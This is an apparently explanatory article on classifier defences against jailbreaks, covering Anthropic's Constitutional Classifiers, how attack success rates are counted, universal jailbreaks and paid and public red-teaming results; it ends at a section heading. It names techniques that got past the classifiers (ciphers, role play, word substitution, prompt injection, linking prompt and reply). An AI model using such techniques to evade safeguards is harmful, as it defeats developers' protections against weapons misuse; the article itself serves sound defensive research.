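# Classifier defences against jailbreaks and their attack success rates across model generations

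## Jailbreaks, classifiers and how attack success is counted

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model so that it gives help its developer meant to withhold. Types include role-play scenarios, very long prompts, ciphers, odd spelling and translation into languages that are rare in the training data. Developers worry most about requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks, where a competent answer could help someone do great damage. Since 2025, several developers have run classifiers alongside their models to stop jailbreaks. These are smaller automated systems that score text or the model's internal state for harm and can block the reply.

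Developers still use the older defence, refusal training, in which they train the model itself to decline harmful requests, partly by teaching it to refuse attacks that have worked before. This usually suffices for plainly worded requests. Disguised requests are harder to stop, because the training covers only the disguises that somebody thought of. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the AI company Anthropic's classifiers, reports that refusals learned from successful attacks did not carry over reliably to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. Anthropic's shorter announcement of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against a version of Claude with refusal training alone, and 4.4% succeeded once classifiers were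 added. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% does not show how often an ordinary user gets past a refusal.

A separate classifier has a narrower job than the model it guards, because it does not have to hold a conversation or follow the user's instructions. Its developer can also retrain it for a new threat without changing the model. An attacker then needs a prompt that gets the model to answer and also keeps the exchange from looking harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy disguise tends to make the answers worse, though how much worse varies widely between attacks. Many classifiers are themselves language models with extra training for the task, so they also fail on some attacks. Developers hope that the classifier and the model will not fail on the same ones.

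### One request, from prompt to reply

A jailbreak might wrap a request for restricted chemistry in an innocent-looking story. An input classifier first reads only the prompt and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the developer set in advance, the system refuses and the model generates nothing. If the story keeps the score below the threshold, the prompt reaches the model.

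The model then starts its reply, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output classifier scores the reply after every token. In Anthropic's first design, this classifier reads only the reply so far and estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful. While the score stays low, each token goes straight to the user's screen. When the reply moves from telling a story to giving a procedure, the score exceeds the threshold and the system stops the reply. If the score never gets that high, the user receives the whole reply.

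The system cannot retract text the user has already read, so a response flagged late has partly leaked. Faults in the software around the classifier can also cause leaks. In Anthropic's paid red-teaming programme, where outsiders had permission to try to break the safeguards, one apparent success turned out to come from a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

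A reply in code words can look innocent to a classifier that reads only the reply. Newer designs therefore use an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. Cunningham and colleagues' version first scores the prompt alone, then rechecks the exchange in batches of tokens as the model writes.

### Universal jailbreaks

No defence of this kind catches everything, and developers worry more about jailbreaks that work repeatedly than about an occasional leaked answer. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues single it out because of what a novice would need to carry out a long scientific procedure. The novice cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the answers have to be reliable. They also have to be specific enough to act on, and the jailbreak has to work on nearly all of the many separate questions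 the procedure raises. A universal jailbreak meets all these needs and in effect gives the novice a model without safeguards. A single leaked answer, however detailed, covers only part of the procedure.

Each study sets its own cut-off for "most". Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten questions in their paid programme. Cunningham and colleagues also report a looser category, the high-risk vulnerability, for jailbreaks that get answers to more than five of eight questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, or 54 of 72. "No universal jailbreak found" is therefore a weaker assurance when the cut-off was ten out of ten. The count also depends on judgement. Four people cleared all eight questions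 in a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, and the company counted one of their jailbreaks as universal. It classed another as borderline because its finder had fed in parts of one answer and reworked the prompt for several questions.

Coverage matters so much because a system can leak most of the instructions for a process and still keep nearly every attacker from obtaining the full set. Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 0.6 chance of obtaining the instructions for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of obtaining all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.006 (one in 165).

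The 0.6 comes from Sharma and colleagues, who based it on the record of their most successful red teamer. Their own model is more favourable to the attacker because it assumes the other 40% of cases yield partial information instead of none. They assume that someone with full detail completes a step 95% of the time, and someone with half the detail 50% of the time. The chance of success is then 0.77 per step and about 7% over ten steps, compared with 60% over ten steps with an unguarded model. That eightfold reduction is useful, but 7% is still much higher than one in 165. The reduction grows with the number of steps, and for a fifty-step process they report a median reduction of about a hundred thousand times. They offer the model only as an illustration.

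Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at each step is independent, but a trick that works on one question will often work on related ones. In the extreme case, a universal jailbreak, the strategy works on either every question or none, so the chance of obtaining all ten steps is 0.6, about a hundred times the product. Retries also help the attacker. Three independent tries at each step raise the chance of success per step from 0.6 to 0.94, and the chance of obtaining all ten to about one half, provided the attacker can recognise which answers are good. The attacker may also be able to get some steps from a textbook or another company's model.

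Uneven difficulty, by contrast, lowers the chance of succeeding at every step. If five steps have a success rate of 0.9 and five have a rate of 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the product drops to 0.0014. Real questions do differ this much. In Anthropic's paid programme, jailbreaks worked on the most resistant question in four of the submitted reports and on the easiest in more than thirty.

### What an attack success rate counts

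The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful content, as judged by a stated grading standard. Nearly all the confusion about it comes from differences in what studies count as an attempt.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name itself misleads, because most studies count goals. A goal is one harmful request on the test list, and an attacker may have many tries at it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this common version out. For n goals with at most K replies each,

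ASR = (number of goals for which at least one of the K replies passes the grader) ÷ n.

Other studies calculate attack success differently. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of harmful replies by the total number of replies evaluated. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three measures in use: the average success rate over all attempts, whether any of N attempts succeeds, and whether any of several variants of an attack succeeds.

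The same test results can give very different attack success rates (ASRs), depending on how successes are counted. Suppose a tester tries twenty requests ten times each. Five of the requests yield a harmful reply on two of their ten tries, and the other fifteen never do. Averaged over all attempts, the ASR is 10 in 200, or 5%. Counted by requests that succeed at least once, it is 5 in 20, or 25%. If a request counts only when all ten tries succeed, it is zero. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that an attack's reported ASR can drop sharply as the number of repetitions it must survive rises from one to ten, because prompts that succeeded once by luck no longer count.

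Some published comparisons are misleading because they give attacks different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise one in which a new attack scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and an established one scored 31%. The new attack had 392 replies per request in which to succeed, while the established one had a single reply. Llama 2 is old, but on any model, a method with a 1% chance of success per reply would score 98% over 392 replies. The researchers also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, fifty times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. This gave a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% reported for the best of seventeen jailbreaks in an earlier study, though the two studies used different graders.

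The list of requests also needs checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one published set that included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the whole set. The MLCommons benchmark addresses this by reporting, beside every ASR, the share of harmful replies to the same requests with no attack. A single ASR may still describe only one of an attack's many settings, so *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the spread of ASRs across variants.

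The measured success rate also depends on the grader. The crudest graders look for stock refusal phrases and count every other reply as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and graded the replies in several ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages was the most successful attack under phrase matching, at 96.0%, but the least successful, at 2.7%, when a language model checked whether the replies were specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 selected replies from one of the models, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

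### Grading against a rubric

Studies of classifiers mostly use a stricter method, which Sharma and colleagues set out. A helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, first answers the harmful question several times. Another model uses these answers to write a rubric, a list of the details that a useful answer contains. A grading model then counts how many of these details appear in the reply under test. The tester compares this count, called the rubric score, with the average score of the helpful-only answers.

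For example, a rubric for a bread recipe might have twelve items: the weight of flour, the amount of water, the salt, the yeast, the kneading time, the length and temperature of the first rise, the shaping, the second rise, the oven temperature, the baking time and a way to tell when the loaf is done. The helpful-only answers, which serve as the unguarded benchmark, include ten of these on average. A reply that gives only the flour, water, yeast and oven temperature scores four, or 40% of the benchmark. The same reply counts as a successful attack under a 25% standard, which requires 2.5 points, but as a failed one under a 50% standard, which requires five.

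Sharma and colleagues required their paid red teamers to reach half the helpful-only score. Their automated test on stored prompts required a quarter, plus at least two distinct harmful topics and a check that the reply was not a refusal. Timm and colleagues also use 50%, but of the rubric itself, so a bread reply with five items would meet the 50% threshold used by Sharma and colleagues but fall one item short of theirs.

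Rubrics reward coverage, and participants in the paid programme earned money by the point. The strongest entries relied heavily on very long replies, which collect points through volume, and on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these high-scoring replies much less useful than those from a helpful-only model. Timm and colleagues supplement the rubric score with separate scores for whether a reply complies and whether it stays on the attacker's question, and require a pass on all three. They do not directly test whether the instructions are correct.

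Graders also make plain mistakes, which distort the measured ASR more as true success becomes rarer. The expected ASR is the true success rate times the share of real successes the grader catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it counts as successes. Timm and colleagues checked 600 graded replies by hand and found that their grader caught 76.4% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. With those figures, a true rate of 0.5% would be measured as 2.7%, five times too high, and about six in seven of the recorded successes would be spurious. The error varied by model (the grader made no such mistake in 100 replies from Claude Opus 4.7), so this calculation illustrates a risk but does not provide a correction to apply. Still, if one published table reports 1% and another reports 2%, the difference may be due to the graders.

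### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run replays a fixed set of stored attacks. Everyone can run the same prompts, and a developer can rerun them after each update, which makes this the natural way to compare two versions of one system. But stored attacks become outdated, because developers patch widely circulated wording and may have trained on the techniques in the set. Timm and colleagues try to avoid this by rewriting the ideas behind public jailbreaks in new words and combining the results into new prompts. Their attacks are still fixed, in that no prompt changes in response to what the target does.

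In an adaptive attack, a person or program repeatedly tries something against the system under test, looks at the result and revises the attempt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks also succeed more often in prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low attack success rates on stored attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. A low rate on stored attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. A failed adaptive search is also weak evidence, because the search takes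 substantial resources and its result depends on the budget and on how well the search suits the defence.

Paid human red teamers bring ingenuity that automated attacks have often lacked. For the first version of its classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered, and 183 people actively participated. Because different systems attract different amounts of effort, Cunningham and colleagues report a vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of serious jailbreaks found per thousand red-teaming queries. Thirteen serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, for instance, is a rate of about 0.019. The rate adjusts for the number of queries but not for the red teamers' skill.

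Contests of this sort differ from real misuse in ways that can make attacks either easier or less likely to succeed. Participants in the public challenge had the advantage of an automatic grader for each reply, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out if they were any good. It also helped participants that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. But someone who can collect the money with half the detail has no reason to look for the rest, and the most capable attackers may not enter. The grader also declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, though a rerun would have changed the outcome for only 0.26%.

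The last kind of test measures how much time or money it takes to find a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, so a yes-or-no result is no longer informative for its purposes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead gives the time experts needed to find a jailbreak, which for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

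Timm and colleagues estimate how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. They imagine an attacker who works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks, tries each on eight requests, drops those that fail on more than half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred. The cost is roughly the price of one query, times the number of candidates tried, times the number of queries used on each. A correction discounts near-duplicates so that minor variations on one trick don't count as separate weaknesses. For Grok 4.5 in July 2026, the estimate was about $58. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, they report with 95% confidence that finding one in a given domain this way would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

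The price assumes FAR.AI's own tools and a random draw from its pool. Against Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer produced 385. Only the first person to find a jailbreak pays for the search. Once someone posts it, others can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

### Why a low rate per attempt is not safety

Suppose that 0.5% of attempts get through a guarded system. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.005 and K = 500, this is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. The chance reaches 50% after about 140 tries, and a simple script can send that many prompts. If an attacker needs answers to ten different steps and makes 500 attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten is still about 43%.

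Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 without a guard. When they put fifty harmful requests to it in plain words, none got a harmful answer on the ordinary test. They then sampled a hundred replies to each request, and the stricter grader judged at least one reply harmful for half of the requests. That is probably an overestimate, because some of the replies were incoherent or off topic and grading a hundred replies per request gives the grader many chances to err. Still, a single refusal from that model was poor evidence that it would refuse the same request again.

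Real attempts are not independent, so the 92% could be too high or too low. It is too high if the 0.5% is an average over very unequal requests. If half of the requests succeed 1% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 0.5%, but the chance of success after 500 tries at a randomly chosen request is only about 50%, because repetition doesn't help with half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues measured the same effect. Across most of the settings they tried, the average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20%, while the rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose as more requests moved from no chance of success to a small one. Repetition helps even less against an input classifier, since an identical prompt should get about the same score each time.

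The estimate is too low if the attacker learns from blocked prompts, because later attempts may be far better than the first. But Anthropic notes that in ordinary service it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers in response. If a developer closed an account after twenty blocked prompts, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have had about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding before needing a new account.

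## Separate classifiers for prompts and replies, trained from written rules

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in early 2025, pair an input classifier with an output classifier. Both are language models trained on examples that another language model generates from a constitution, a plain-English list of the content to block and the content to allow. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without collecting real harmful conversations or labelling them by hand.

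### The written rules

Sharma and colleagues published one of these constitutions, for chemical weapons. Its section on harmful content covers acquiring, producing, preparing for use and delivering the most tightly controlled agents, as well as getting around export controls and suppliers' checks.

The harmless part is much longer. It lists ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and photosynthesis, and everyday requests that involve no chemistry, such as a workout plan. It also lists requests that are plainly harmful but have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing scams and counterfeit money. Treating those as harmless limits the classifier to detecting harmful chemistry and leaves other harms to the model's refusal training. A few entries use terms from the harmful part in innocent contexts, such as scaling up agricultural production or developing release systems for a computer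 program. They presumably keep the classifier from treating a phrase like "scaling up production" as a warning sign in itself.

The harmless list helps the classifiers catch attacks as well as spare ordinary users. Adding the examples generated from it improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers in the comparison were already trained on a fixed pool of harmless text. This is probably because Anthropic sets the threshold so that the system blocks only a small share of harmless requests. A classifier that often gives harmless chemistry text a high score needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, which lets more attacks through. Leaving out any one of the three groups of harmless entries made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

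### From rules to training examples

A helpful-only model writes prompts that span the categories in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. A model with refusal training would decline to write the harmful examples. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or drifts off the subject, so another model filters the results. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial. A polite refusal labelled "harmful" would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

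Prompts written this way are cleaner and more direct than real attacks, so the next step, augmentation, produces many versions of each example. It translates the text into other languages, paraphrases it, changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) or rewrites it in the style of a known jailbreak, and it can combine several of these changes. Each version keeps the meaning of the original and therefore its label, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms.

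Automated red teaming goes beyond these fixed changes by giving a helpful-only model descriptions of known techniques and having it write new attacks, some very long or spread over several turns. Anthropic's early attempts to train on these attacks made the classifiers worse. Many of the attacks drew out harmful replies that did not answer the original question, and the resulting classifiers blocked too many harmless prompts. The researchers then kept only the attacks whose replies overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question. They added about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and the harmless questions made up less than 2% of the training examples.

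It is unclear how much this step helps. It improved the prototype's classifiers, but Anthropic left it out of the later version that screens for chemical weapons. In early experiments for that version, the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they made it harder for the classifier to learn the boundary between the two.

The training set also contains harmless prompts and replies. Anthropic obtained these from contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

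### The input classifier

Anthropic framed judging prompts as next-token prediction, the task language models are mostly trained on. A fixed template surrounds the conversation with a description of what counts as harmful and ends with an unfinished sentence, "The dialog was". The model can continue with "harmful" or "not harmful", so its next word is the verdict, and the probability of that word can serve as the score.

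An alternative to next-token prediction is a value head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number. Next-token prediction did better in a direct comparison, especially for the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it makes fuller use of what the model has already learned about language, while a value head adds new parameters that can overfit (fit the training examples too closely). The template also restates the task every time.

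The output classifier is weak against coded replies, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block any prompt that tries to set up a cipher or another form of coded communication, whatever the message contains. The template also includes a rule to flag completely unintelligible text. These rules catch some harmless prompts, such as a student's request to practise a cipher with the model.

### The output classifier

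The output classifier has to give a verdict after every token. Anthropic used a value head for it despite the lower accuracy, because that made it simpler to check replies as they stream to the user. After token t, the head produces a number, which a standard function converts into a score s_t between 0 and 1. The training label y belongs to the reply as a whole, and is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. For a reply of T tokens, training minimises

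loss = λ × L_next + BCE(y, p_1) + BCE(y, p_2) + … + BCE(y, p_T).

Here p_t is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the complete reply is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, measures how wrong the estimate is, and equals −ln(p_t) for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 if the reply is harmful and 2.3 if it is harmless. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Including L_next trains the model to keep predicting ordinary text while it learns to classify, which helps prevent overfitting.

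The simplest choice is the direct score, p_t = s_t. Each position in the reply then counts separately, and training is stable. The other choice is the running maximum, M_t = max(s_1, …, s_t), which is the highest score so far and can never fall.

Training on the running maximum, M_t, matches how the classifier is used. The system stops a reply the first time a score exceeds the threshold, and no later score can reverse that. The user never sees the rest of the reply, even if it would have been harmless. The system has stopped a reply by token t exactly when M_t has exceeded the threshold, so training on M_t teaches the classifier to predict the quantity that determines whether a reply is stopped.

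For example, suppose a ten-token reply scores 0.1 at every token except the third, where it scores 0.9. If the reply is harmless, the third token is a false alarm that would have stopped the reply. The ten BCE terms add up to 3.3 with the direct score, because nine of the ten estimates were good, but to 18.6 with the running maximum, because the estimate stays at 0.9 from the third token on. Training on the running maximum therefore penalises a lone false alarm much more heavily. If the reply is harmful, the third token is a correct alarm. The loss is then 20.8 with the direct score, mostly from low scores on text that the user would never have seen, and 5.4 with the running maximum.

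The running maximum also has a drawback. Only the token with the highest score so far receives any correction, so most of the reply teaches the classifier nothing, and training can become unstable. Anthropic therefore moves from one measure to the other by degrees:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × M_t.

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the last quarter uses the running maximum alone. Sharma and colleagues found that the running maximum improved performance and that raising ω gradually kept training stable.

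*TRACE* (2026) describes a later detector whose risk estimate also can only rise. If q_i is the risk at token i, the total after t tokens is 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_t), so many mildly suspicious tokens can together trigger a stop. A running maximum depends only on the highest score so far, although each score in Anthropic's system already reflects all the text before it.

Cunningham and colleagues later described a problem with training on one label for the whole reply. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, the loss pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5.

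One remedy is to mark where the harm begins. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) does this for a freely downloadable output guard that also learns from a constitution, labelling the tokens before that point as safe and the rest as unsafe. But about 98% of the harmful replies in the first training set were harmful from the first token, so the guard, which reads the prompt as well as the reply, learned to judge the prompt instead. Given pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Anthropic's first output classifier could not rely on the prompt in this way because its input did not include it.

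Sharma and colleagues measured how often harmful text reaches the user before the output classifier flags the reply. They took replies that the classifier had blocked in their automated test and cut each one at the token where the classifier's score exceeded the threshold. In about 1.2% of all attack attempts, the text the user would already have seen was harmful. The main results of that test are based on grades for whole replies, so they leave these cases out.

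### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic first tested the method on a prototype that covered CBRN weapons. It built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. The company received 800 applications to its paid red-teaming programme and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before. About 183 became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic described the system's design to those it invited and, for most of the programme, let them revise each report once after telling them which answers had passed.

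Participants had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten target questions. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, using usage logs calibrated with the hours that 69 participants reported. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the cautious end of the range. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

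The participants submitted 113 reports. Anthropic set aside 28 that were invalid, concerned the wrong subject or had been replaced by a resubmission. None of the rest answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model, although nine answered more than six. No report answered more than five questions in the full detail of a helpful-only model, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report at first seemed to answer all ten, but only because of the 128-token software fault mentioned earlier.

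The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the pass mark on his blog, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. The nine reports support him, since a system that answers seven dangerous questions in half the detail has clearly leaked some information. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a novice needs nearly every step, and that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Both points are reasonable. The test gives good evidence about complete sets of instructions but much weaker evidence about single answers.

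A larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. A classifier that blocks nearly half of all traffic will also block many attacks, even if it isn't especially good at recognising them. The failure of 183 people to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist attacks.

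Anthropic has some evidence that the robustness did not depend on the refusals. It trained improved classifiers on the prototype's constitution, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts against them. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, and false positives on ordinary traffic fell to about 1.74%. But the red teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody in the programme had attacked the improved classifiers directly.

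### What each part contributed

To measure what each part of the prototype added, Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the programme's prompts against four versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against the helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. Refusal training lowered this to about 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

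Refusal training hardly helped against these prompts. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that remained, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. Because the output classifier came last, its count includes only attacks that the input classifier had missed. On its own, it might have caught many of the attacks that the input classifier stopped, so these figures don't show that it is the less valuable of the two.

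The model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, which seems odd. The researchers attribute this to the rewording described earlier. A helpful-only model willingly answers a question that rewording has made nearly harmless, but the answer contains too few of the details in the rubric to count as harmful. A random sample of prompts probably also includes many rough first attempts that would not have worked on any model.

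The 16% is therefore the practical ceiling in this test, and the other results are easier to interpret as fractions of it. About seven-eighths of the workable attacks still succeeded against refusal training, and about one in thirty succeeded against the full system.

### A version that could go into service

The prototype refused too much and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a second version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic made the constitution explicit about what counts as harmless, generated more training data, used more kinds of augmentation and reset the thresholds. It also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is cheaper to run.

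The researchers started from a version of Haiku that had not been trained to behave as an assistant. It gave better results than either the finished assistant or a helpful-only version. They suggest that assistant training leaves a model with fixed associations about harm, such as between any discussion of explosives and danger, and that these interfere when the constitution makes finer distinctions.

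The test combined published jailbreaks, attacks that the researchers' own red teamers had found, and changes such as translation and ciphers. The researchers removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also set aside 5,681 prompts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to beat classifiers. This is the test in which the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. No single technique obtained answers to all ten questions.

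This result may be slightly better than the classifiers would achieve in deployment. The researchers chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives below set limits, but a company deploying the classifiers has to set thresholds before it sees the attacks.

The 86% and under 5% look much worse than the 14% and 0.5% from the prototype, but the two tests measured different things.

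| | Test of the prototype's parts | Automated test of the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Random 10% of those from the paid programme | Machine-made combinations of jailbreak techniques |
| Prompts that fail on a helpful-only model | Kept | Removed |
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Detail needed for success | Half the helpful-only score | A quarter of it, with at least two harmful topics |
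| Success with refusal training alone | About 14% | 86% |
| Success with both classifiers | 0.5% | Under 5% |

The treatment of failed prompts probably accounts for most of the gap. The highest possible success rate was 16% in the prototype's test but close to 100% in the automated test, which kept only attacks that work on an unguarded model. As shares of those maximums, the two tests' results are similar, at about 88% and 86% with refusal training alone and about 3% and 4.4% with both classifiers. The adjusted figures still don't establish which version is stronger, because the tests differ in subject, attacks and pass mark. The automated test's lower pass mark, for example, makes it easier for an attack to count as a success.

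The second version disrupted ordinary use far less. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement that this increase was not statistically significant, but chemists were affected more than the average user. Among 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one.

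Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They calculated this from Anthropic's price list and the length of real conversations, assuming an efficient set-up, and did not measure it in service. In their sample, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so nearly all the extra cost comes from the input classifier, which processes about 30 times as much text as the output classifier.

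Developers can also instruct a general model to judge each prompt and reply, without special training. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning before each verdict, and with 32 worked examples. All three versions caught fewer attacks than the trained Haiku classifiers, refused more ordinary conversations, and cost more. On this evidence, the training matters more than the model's size.

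### Larger classifiers and more data

When the training is the same, however, size does help. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. Among the input classifiers, the larger ones also lost less accuracy when the attacks used unfamiliar techniques. At equal robustness, larger classifiers generally wrongly flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions, which suggests that the smaller ones had not learned enough chemistry to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones.

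Haiku classifiers trained on larger shares of the training set were substantially more robust, and more kinds of augmentation generally improved them further. Anthropic can generate new examples without human labour, so adding data is an inexpensive way to improve a classifier.

Surprisingly, the output classifiers did better on attacks that used unfamiliar techniques than on familiar ones. A prompt disguised in a way that is new to the input classifier can still produce an ordinary-looking harmful reply, and the output classifier had been trained on many of those. The researchers also suspect that the unfamiliar attacks more often garbled the model's answers, which made the answers look suspicious.

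*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an open input classifier inspired by Anthropic's method. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 92.0 on F1, and its 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 90.9. F1 combines how many harmful prompts a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. The larger version had a lower false alarm rate (3.5% versus 4.3%) but did not catch more harmful prompts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports higher scores for smaller models than for larger ones. Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. These scores mix a classifier's ability with its strictness, because a model that flags more will do better on a test full of attacks. Sharma and colleagues' comparison holds the false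 positive rate fixed, so it is better evidence about the effect of size, although it covers only one company's models and one way of training them.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Visitors tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. On the third day the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

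About 13,960 people tried it. Anthropic's analysis focuses on the 339 who passed at least one level. Together they spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. On the first day, the technology news site VentureBeat reported an interface fault that let some users move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model. The paid programme had also had problems with the software around the classifiers.

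Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but the four winners mentioned earlier did so in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak and another used a borderline case. HackerOne, which helped run both the challenge and the earlier programme, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* (2025) that the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The most successful approaches included ciphers, role play, innocent substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. Ciphers worked mainly against the output classifier, even though Anthropic had trained the input classifier to block them.

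The paid programme had taken a similar number of hours and produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic may have reduced the system's robustness by making it less strict, but the challenge was also easier. It had eight questions instead of ten and covered one type of weapon instead of four. Participants could also check their answers with an automatic grader as they went along, while the paid red teamers usually got one round of feedback per report. The published results don't show how much each of these differences mattered, but they show that a determined person could find a universal jailbreak against classifiers of this design within a week.

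Anthropic had presented Constitutional Classifiers as one layer of defence among several, and in May 2025 it deployed them with its new model Claude Opus 4, together with monitoring for jailbreaks that got through and a standing reward programme for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), further testing showed that part of the system's weakness lay in its basic design, because attackers could link a prompt and a reply in ways that neither classifier could detect alone.

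## Judging the whole exchange cheaply with a probe and a second check

In January 2026 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers++, a redesign that addresses two problems with its first system. Each of the original two classifiers read only half of the conversation, and a prompt or a reply can look harmless when read alone. Together they also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Reading both halves together made the system harder to beat but more expensive, so most of the redesign aims to reduce that cost.

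### Reading the prompt and reply together

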